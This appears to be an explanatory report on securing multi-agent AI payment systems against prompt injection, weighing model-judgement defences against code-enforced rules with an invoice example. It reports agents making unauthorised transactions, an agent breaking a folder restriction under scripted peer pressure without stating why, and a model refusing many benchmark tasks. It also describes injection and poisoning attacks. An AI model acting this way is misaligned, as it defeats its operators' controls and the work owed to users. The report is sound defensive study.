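OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes identity and privilege abuse in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. *AI Identity* reports that this entry explicitly covers attacks on delegation chains and on roles that one agent inherits from another. In 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favoured least privilege in its advice on zero-trust security. Under least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. Shrinking permissions at each delegation applies that principle to every handoff.

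There is less agreement on how to write the permissions down. *AI Identity* reports that a NIST project on the identity of software and AI agents cites the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption by companies. Token exchange can list the agents in a chain, but a payment service also needs the limits each agent passed on.

Reid and colleagues explain why the missing format matters more in some systems than in others. Their study for the Australian government, which does not commit the government to any policy, distinguishes three settings:

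- Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents and can impose its own rules on them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and have to agree on common rules.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure where no central authority governs them.

The invoice system belongs to the first setting, so the accounts department could choose its own format for grants and have its payment service enforce them without waiting for a standard. If suppliers' agents began dealing directly with the company's agents, the company and its suppliers would have to agree on how to express a grant and who may issue one. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity as part of the infrastructure that such controls need but that researchers and standards bodies have not yet provided.

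## Whether a model's judgement can serve as the boundary

Training the specialist and adding a reviewer both rely on a model to recognise a bad instruction, while tracking the origin of text and shrinking permissions are based on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail. How far a company can rely on a model's judgement depends on how often the model fails under deliberate attack, and on whether anything else can stop the payment when it fails.

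### When the validator fails and the executor does not

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a system to count failures of judgement separately from harmful actions. A Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task along in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, the Validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and the Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator run on the same 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The team wrote 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the set three times under each main condition.

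They tried two attacks:

- **Memory poisoning** replaces the Validator with a routine that forges an approval without calling the model. The routine also holds the secret key that signs approvals.
- **Agent hijacking** plants a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieves, with a confidence score and a claim about where the approval came from. The Validator reads the Researcher's summary without knowing its source.

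The Executor requires a signed, single-use token that covers one task, and it uses a "policy oracle", a program that independently checks whether the rules permit the action.

To measure compromise at the agent under attack, Safin and colleagues define the Judgment Bypass Rate as

JBR = *N*_b / *N*_a,

where *N*_a is the number of unsafe tasks under attack and *N*_b is the number in which the attack bypassed the Validator's genuine review. The table compares it with the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out and the share of safe tasks that the system blocked. The Observer in the last row is an extra filter.

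| Attack | Executor's checks | Judgement bypassed | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Hijacking, with Observer | On | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

The experiment assumed the 100% figure for memory poisoning, because it replaced the model with the forging routine. Those rows show that the Executor's checks can hold when the Validator's judgement is worthless, but they don't show how easily an attacker could fool the Validator.

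Hijacking is the real test of judgement, and the Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, even with the Executor's checks off. But it also rejected about half of the safe tasks, because the forged approval made them look suspicious. An attacker could use this to delay a company's genuine payments. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% is probably due to chance, since the Executor's checks can only stop tasks that the Validator has already approved.

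Safin and colleagues then removed the Executor's protections one at a time, under memory poisoning. With only the signed token, the results were the same as with no protection, because the attacker held the key and could sign anything. With only the policy oracle, the Executor carried out no unsafe task. They ran the 60 tasks only once and did not test an attacker without the key, though the token should help in that case.

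The oracle's success also calls for some caution. Its rules at first copied the correct answers for the 60 tasks, so it could hardly fail. The researchers repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources that did not use those answers, and again no unsafe task went through. But the same group had written both the tasks and the list, and the list matched the tasks in every case. A company's own list would probably fit its work less closely.

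The Observer is one more call to the same model, placed between the Researcher and the Validator. It looks for claims that another agent has already approved the task and removes them, leaving the rest of the summary. It cannot approve or block anything. With the Observer in place, false alarms fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the Validator approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%). Safin and colleagues think it had approved none before because it was suspicious of everything. Once the forged approval was gone, the Validator had to judge the tasks themselves, and it made a few mistakes, which the oracle stopped.

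The forged approvals were also easy to spot. In a separate check on 120 matched summaries, the Observer identified all 120 correctly. The Observer would have nothing to remove from a brief for invoice C, because a new account number is not a claim that anyone has approved it.

### Fourteen attack routes

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested a wider range of attacks. The test system had a manager and five other agents that retrieved financial documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. Paul and Nandy listed 14 routes by which an attacker's text can make an agent exceed its role, and tried 50 texts on each.

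The table gives success rates for four groups of routes. At the baseline, the agents had only written instructions to refuse unauthorised requests.

| Route | Baseline | Signed messages | Sanitising | Limited tools | Anomaly detection | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input (3 routes) | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool output (4) | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
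| Messages between agents (4) | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Manipulating the manager (3) | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Sanitising is the defence that comes closest to relying on a model's judgement. A small classifier examines every message that enters or leaves an agent and is meant to distinguish data from instructions, while other code checks format and length. Sanitising worked well on tool output but made no difference to attacks in messages between agents, even though it examined those too. Paul and Nandy do not explain why. The reason may be that agents normally send each other instructions, so finding one is weaker evidence of an attack.

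The result for signed messages overstates how well signing would protect against a case like invoice C. Paul and Nandy reason that planted text cannot forge a signature, so the receiving agent can ignore unsigned messages. But as the previous section explained, a misled manager's signature is still valid. The ablation by Safin and colleagues also suggests this weakness.

All the figures have other limits. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and the baseline for each route is the highest rate among the three. Paul and Nandy put the remaining success rate with all four defences at 4.2%, but weighting their results by the number of routes gives 3.2%. They also revised the attack texts to get past the written instructions, then kept them fixed when testing the defences. They cite a review of 78 studies that puts the success rate of attackers who adapt to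 leading defences above 85%.

### The developers' figures for 2026

Newer models resist planted text much better. The security company Gray Swan runs a prompt injection test, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish the results in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. The figures from Anthropic's card are taken from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes them, and the rest come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

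| Model | Developer's card | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a different score in each card, so the tests or settings must have differed. The 8.5% for Astra is therefore not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5. On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

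The setting matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Browsers were also a weak point until recently, but according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is the best result so far for the view that a model's judgement can serve as the boundary.

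These tests mostly cover text that stays in tool output, but the specialist receives the brief for invoice C as a user message. How often a model refuses harmful requests from its user may be more relevant, and that trend is less reassuring. In Anthropic's tests of agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

OpenAI's card includes one test of messages from other agents. The researchers gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. But nobody had told either model to take orders from the board, so ignoring it was easier than ignoring a manager's brief. OpenAI says its tests did not cover communication between agents working for the same user in one Codex harness.

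Anthropic's tests have a similar gap. Anthropic had another of its models review a draft of the alignment section of the Opus 5 card. According to the review, internal reports suggested that Opus 5 could pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them, and the tests covered few settings with several agents. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to include such settings in future.

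Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions also test a model's judgement. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces that had both, though every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases and Astra in 6.8%. With written rules about when to ask the user, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so rates in ordinary use should be lower, but a specialist that pays invoice B would be making this kind of mistake.

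### What repetition does to a small failure rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The delegation attacks on Claude Code described earlier succeeded in 31.7% of attempts. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.683⁵, or about 85%. A defence that stops about two-thirds of attacks therefore gives little protection if the attacker can send five invoices.

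Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The reported rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so many of the later attempts go into scenarios where the attacker has little chance. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts, because *p* would rise from one attempt to the next.

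Even at a 0.2% success rate, an attacker who sent one tampered invoice to each of 500 companies could expect one success on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. It also matters whether the worker reports the attempts that fail. If it reports the note on invoice C, the company can warn the supplier and watch for more, but if it silently ignores the note, the attacker can try again next month.

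By contrast, a payment service that accepts only approved accounts refuses the attacker's account on the thousandth attempt as it did on the first.

### When two checks miss the same attack

Adding a reviewer to a trained specialist should reduce the failure rate, but the reduction depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. If each misses a share *q* of bad payments and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss a share

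*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

Suppose a model and its reviewer each miss 17% of the actions they should block, as auto mode did with overeager actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 3% of those actions get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, about 10% do, and with a correlation of 1, the full 17% do, so the reviewer adds nothing.

Similar models are likely to fail on many of the same inputs because they learned from much the same text. An attacker can also test a note on a public model before planting it, and a note that fools that model has a good chance of fooling a reviewer built on it. Using models from different developers should help.

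Using a different model for the reviewer would not help where both models lack the same information, as the specialist and a reviewer without supplier records do with invoice C, or where a wrong label on the brief misleads both. Giving the reviewer better inputs would probably reduce these shared failures more than changing its model would.

Checks can also interfere with each other, as the Observer did when it removed the clue that had made the Validator suspicious.

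### Pressure from teammates

An agent's judgement can also fail when nobody is attacking it. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa) describes an experiment by Check Point, a security vendor that sells a product for controlling agents. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that needed a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. The correct response was to report the problem and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read updates on a shared board from ten teammates, whose messages the researchers had scripted.

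Direct arguments for opening the restricted folder made the agent less likely to open it. The agent opened it in 33% of runs without such arguments, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs, and 17% when one teammate asked the agent to return a favour.

The agent was much more likely to break the rule when teammates first agreed to follow it and then reported that they had changed their minds. In the main series, it opened the folder in 44% of runs with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight. No teammate asked it to do the same. Across more than 400 violations, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as its reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no reason.

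The experiment used one unnamed model, and the researchers adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time to begin with. The 98% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work, but the increase from 44% is hard to explain except by the reversals. PsyPost describes an academic experiment that found a related tendency in older models. In groups of 50, each agent started with one of two arbitrary letters as its "opinion" and could see the others' choices. With GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, every group reached full agreement, though nobody had told the agents to conform.

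In the invoice system, several payments specialists might share a board where some report paying invoices over the limit. Another specialist could then follow their example and pay invoice B without receiving any improper instruction, so training it to rank instructions would not address the cause. A reviewer that saw only the user's limit and the proposed payment could still stop the payment. Reviewers could also influence one another, so a company that uses several should hide each one's verdict from the others until all have answered.

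### A test that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would use the newest models on payment tasks in a real harness and deliver the planted text to the specialist as a brief from its manager. The attackers would know the defence and revise their text after each failure. The researchers would report results after one, 15 and 200 attempts. Some tasks would include genuine changes of bank account, so that a model could not score well by rejecting everything unfamiliar.

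The researchers would run the same attacks against a trained specialist alone, a specialist with a reviewer, and a system that also enforces rules in code. For each setup, they would record how often the attacks got past the models' judgement, how often money reached the attacker and how many genuine payments went through. They would also record which attacks both the specialist and the reviewer missed, to measure how correlated their errors are.

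If the specialist and the reviewer together still stopped nearly every attack after 200 attempts, and genuine payments went through, enforced rules would add too little to be worthwhile. If the bypass rate kept rising with the number of attempts while the rules still stopped the attackers' payments, a model's judgement would be too weak to serve as the boundary for a payment tool. The researchers should test every version with and without access to the supplier records, because if a model fails only without them, giving it better information would help more than training it better.

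## What enforced boundaries cost and what they let through

Rules in code can block payments to the attacker's account on every attempt, but they block some genuine work too, and someone has to write and maintain them. They also don't prevent a mistaken payment that the rules allow.

### Tasks lost to a fixed plan

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many harmless tasks agents could still complete under CaMeL, which fixes its program before reading any outside text. Besides MultiAgentDojo, they used AssetOpsBench, in which a manager and four specialists handle tasks about industrial equipment. They removed 29 of its 141 tasks because the necessary data did not exist. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

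| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL in each agent | AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL in each agent | MultiAgentDojo, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
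| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The MultiAgentDojo figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because the researchers left out 52 that the model refused. Fable 5 completed about 67 tasks without CaMeL, so a refusal in any one of the three setups was apparently enough to exclude a task. Over all 97 tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% without CaMeL to 52.6% with multi-CaMeL.

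Peters-Gill and colleagues call the drop in completed tasks modest for the strongest models, which seems generous. With multi-CaMeL, Fable 5 lost 20.5 percentage points on AssetOpsBench and 6.7 on MultiAgentDojo, while GPT-5.5 lost 8.0 and 20.6. Each model lost about a fifth of all tasks on one of the two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had also resisted every MultiAgentDojo attack without CaMeL, so the defense added no measured security on that benchmark.

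The success rates may also overstate how well CaMeL completes tasks. In one multi-CaMeL run that the researchers describe as completing its task, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites. The manager's program fetched both sites, but the manager had already written the feedback into the program. The feedback praised the "clean design" of a page that contained little more than an email address and the planted attack.

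A payments policy, which these tests lacked, would block some further calls, so the full cost of a working system would probably be higher.

### Why a manager that replans loses most

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing what the tools returned. The results showed that another step was needed, but the program didn't include it.

Suppose invoice A arrives as a scanned image and the worker's file reader returns an error. An ordinary manager would read the error and send the file to an agent that can handle images. A CaMeL manager can do this only if its program already allows for it.

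A simple model shows how quickly such surprises add up. Suppose each step has a probability *u* of an unforeseen result, and the manager recovers from a share *r* of them. A task with *n* steps then succeeds with probability

(1 − *u*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

With *u* = 5% and *n* = 10, a manager that recovers from 80% of surprises completes about 90% of its tasks, while a fixed program, which can't recover (*r* = 0), completes about 60%. Fixing the steps therefore reduces task completion more for managers that depend more on recovery.

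A stronger model can reduce *u* by planning for more errors. In one AssetOpsBench run, Fable 5 wrote a program that included a second, differently worded brief to use if a specialist reported a failure. This may be why the strongest models lost fewer tasks.

The loss is hard to avoid entirely, because Triedman and colleagues exploited error recovery with their false error messages. FIDES lets its planner react to an error, but a planner that reads an untrusted error message may no longer be able to make a payment. As a compromise, the manager could replan only on an error code from a short fixed list, such as "file missing" or "unreadable". An attacker might still trigger the wrong code, but could not add instructions to it.

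### Tokens and running costs

The extra models and checks also cost money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text developers pay for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens. No other defence in the comparison used more tokens.

*SPIDES* (2026) applies label tracking to agents that operate a web browser. The estimated cost per task was $0.37 to $1.42, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an unprotected agent. Actual costs could differ because the logs did not separate out cached input, which developers often get at a discount.

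A company could easily justify an extra dollar to protect a €4,800 payment. The same increase would matter more to a business whose agents handle thousands of small requests a day. Checking permissions needs no extra model, so it adds much less overhead, as SAGA's short delays showed.

### The work of writing rules

CaMeL needs a description of every tool's output format, because its planning model writes code to process the results without seeing them. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both benchmarks. They regard this as a modest, one-time job, but a company would have to repeat part of it whenever a tool changed.

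Someone also has to write the policies. *SPA* (2026), a study of agents that keep information between requests, notes that detailed policies can express more than a simple ordering of labels. With such policies, the security guarantee depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. If the company added a second payment tool and forgot to require an approved payee for it, labeling the attacker's account number correctly would not prevent the transfer.

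Label tracking needs exceptions too. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) examined label creep, in which a restrictive label spreads to everything that uses the labelled data. They simulated agents without language models and counted the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Rearranging the agents reduced this share, but even an ideal arrangement, in which every agent passed results directly to the agents that needed them, left some work under restrictive labels.

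The researchers conclude that developers need safe ways to lower a label. Their simulation was about secrecy, but labels for untrusted text spread the same way. In the invoice system, the exception for names on the company's supplier list provides a safe way to lower the label.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that strict label rules can stop an agent from following outside documentation that it legitimately needs, and suggests human approval in these cases. But people click through approval prompts, so they would probably give the requests little scrutiny if the system asked about every supplier.

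### Gaps in the security frameworks

A company that has to write its own rules might look for help in published security frameworks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scored 16 of these frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 meant a direct and specific remedy.

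All nine threat categories averaged below 1.6 across the frameworks. Exploitation of trust between agents, the category closest to invoice C, averaged 1.369. The lowest average, 1.231, was for non-determinism, where a model can behave differently on the same input. OWASP's work on agents did best overall, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, but it offered a direct remedy for only 14.5%.

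According to Nguyen and colleagues, two government publications give no guidance on verifying trust that passes from one agent to another: the 2023 guidelines on secure AI development from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its international partners, and a 2024 information sheet on deploying AI securely from the US National Security Agency and its partners. Both appeared before multi-agent systems became common.

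The exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern. An AI model generated the original list of threats, and the researchers describe an initial review by one certified specialist. The paper also contradicts itself. According to its abstract, no framework covers most of the threats in any category, but a framework that covers 65.3% of all the threats must cover most of those in at least one category. The scores also don't measure whether the recommended remedies work.

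### Adoption in products

By late 2026, label tracking had reached at least one major vendor's products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's kit for building agents. According to the announcement, most agents in production relied on a defensive system prompt or a homemade allowlist.

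Microsoft's documentation describes FIDES as an "experimental feature" that developers access through a separate security module. Microsoft's safety guidance also leaves developers responsible for validating inputs, securing data flows and configuring tools, so they still have to write the rules themselves.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how developers can build the same approach into agents based on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding harness. This is evidence that the design can work with an existing product, but not that ordinary Copilot CLI users have it.

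Support for a fixed order of steps is more developed. In July 2026, Microsoft released version 1.0 of a feature that lets developers use a configuration file to specify how agents coordinate, where the work branches and when people step in. Microsoft presents it mainly as making these arrangements easier to review and change. Like ControlValve, such a file could keep an agent out of a task but would not check the account number on invoice C.

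Claude Code and Codex rely mainly on permission reviewers, sandboxes and fixed rules. So there is good evidence that label tracking is available to developers as an option, but not that any widely used harness uses it by default.

### Invoice D

Suppose the supplier on invoice A, still waiting for its money, sends the invoice again with a new number. The new invoice, D, is for €4,800, cites the same purchase order and gives the supplier's real account. The agents pay both invoices, although the company owes the money only once.

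The payment meets every condition in the user's grant because the amount is under €5,000, the account is on the approved list and the month is right. The document is also genuine, so checking for planted text would find nothing.

Enforcement guarantees only that every payment follows the rules, not that the user wants it. Good rules block invoice C but allow invoice D, which the user doesn't want to pay. Stricter rules allow fewer payments, but may also block some that the user wants.

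For example, the payment service could allow only one payment per purchase order. That would stop invoice D, but it would also block the second invoice for an order delivered in two parts. A better rule would cap the total paid against each order at the order's value. Invoice D would then fail, because it would bring the total to €9,600 on an order worth €4,800. But if the order were worth €9,600 and only half the goods had arrived, the duplicate would still go through.

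Someone also has to think of such a rule in advance, and the user's request does not mention duplicates. Boundaries do not give the agent the missing fact that the company has already paid, but they limit the damage by restricting what it can do. The €4,800 goes to a known supplier that can return it or deduct it from the next bill, whereas money sent to the attacker on invoice C would probably be gone.

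A fixed plan can make this kind of mistake harder to notice. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist could not find data for the exact machine or period in its brief and returned data for a similar one. The manager's program, written before the reply arrived, carried on with the wrong data. In the invoice system, a worker that could not open this month's folder might return last month's invoices, which the company had already paid. The amounts, suppliers and account numbers would all be genuine, but an ordinary manager might notice the dates.

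### The four approaches compared

In the table below, the manager's brief for invoice B mistakenly omits the €5,000 limit, and the worker's report passes the attacker's account number for invoice C to the manager. There is no rule about duplicates.

| Approach | Invoice B: €7,200, over the limit | Invoice C: €3,900, attacker's account | Invoice D: €4,800, duplicate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
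| Trained specialist | Goes through, because nothing in the specialist's input conflicts with the order | Goes through, because the account number looks ordinary | Goes through, because the order looks ordinary | The specialist ranks instructions perfectly but lacks the user's sentence, the supplier records and past payments |
| Reviewer at each handoff | Stopped, because the amount exceeds the limit in the user's own message | Goes through, because the user named no accounts | Probably goes through, because it fits the request, though two similar payments might look suspicious | The reviewer has the user's messages and the payment details but no company records, and is lenient about details the user left out |
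| Tracking of origin | Stopped, because the fixed program sends larger invoices to the user | Stopped, because the account number did not come from company records | Goes through, because the account number did come from company records | The program includes the limit, the labels are correct and a policy requires a payee from the records |
| Shrinking permissions | Stopped, because the amount exceeds the cap in the grant | Stopped, because the account is not on the approved list | Goes through, because it meets every condition | The grant is correct, the list contains account numbers and the payment service enforces both |

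Tracking stops invoice B only because CaMeL's program contains the limit, since labels do not restrict amounts. Supplier records would help the specialist or the reviewer with invoice C. Similarly, a list of past payments might let either of them notice that invoice D is a duplicate, even if nobody had thought to write a rule against duplicates.

### Combining the approaches

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding label tracking to least privilege, and a variation on invoice C shows why. Suppose the attacker controls another company on the approved list, and the planted note names that company's account. The permissions allow the payment because the account is approved. A label policy would block it by requiring the account to come from the records for the supplier on the purchase order. Permissions are still useful for limiting amounts, which labels do not cover.

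Invoice D is the best argument for adding a model to these two. Code can stop a duplicate that someone anticipated, but a model with the payment history could also flag a payment that is unusual in a way no one anticipated. Even an unreliable model could be useful, because the rules would already have limited the possible loss. In Paul and Nandy's tests on older models, four defences together also worked better than any one alone.

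Each check can also block genuine payments. If four checks each wrongly block 2% of them, and their errors are independent, together they block about 7.8%. A company that adds a reviewer because of invoice D should therefore measure how many ordinary invoices it delays, and may prefer to have it flag doubtful payments for a person to check instead of blocking them.

### Using fewer agents

The company could also remove handoffs instead of guarding them. A single agent would still have the user's sentence in its context when it paid, so whether it paid invoice B would not depend on what a manager agent included in a handoff.

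There is some evidence that dividing tools among specialists has little effect on success rates. When Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools this way, the average success rate without CaMeL changed only from 71.0% to 71.7%, and the difference was within the margin of error for every model. But each AgentDojo environment has only 11 to 28 tools. Companies with hundreds of tools might still gain from dividing them, for the reasons Microsoft and Anthropic give.

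A single agent would also read the note on invoice C while it had access to the payment tool. Under strict label tracking, everything it did after opening the first invoice would count as untrusted. Gregory and colleagues found that restrictive labels affected a smaller share of tool calls as the number of agents increased from five to 20, because each agent's separate context helped keep the labels from spreading. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the share further.

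In the simulation, having one central manager relay every message also put more tool calls under restrictive labels. When four of a task's 20 calls were sensitive, the restricted share was about five percentage points higher than in the ideal arrangement. Direct links between all agents matched the ideal, but the number of links to monitor grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Direct links would also let the worker contact the payments specialist, the kind of contact through which weak agents recruited strong ones in ServiceNow's product.

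In the invoice system, the payments specialist is probably the most promising agent to replace with ordinary code, because sending a payment for a known supplier, order and amount requires no judgement. No model could then misread "Process invoice B", and the worker that reads the invoices would still have no access to the bank. The code would need the same limits on payee and amount as the specialist, and it would pay invoice D unless someone had given it a rule about duplicates.
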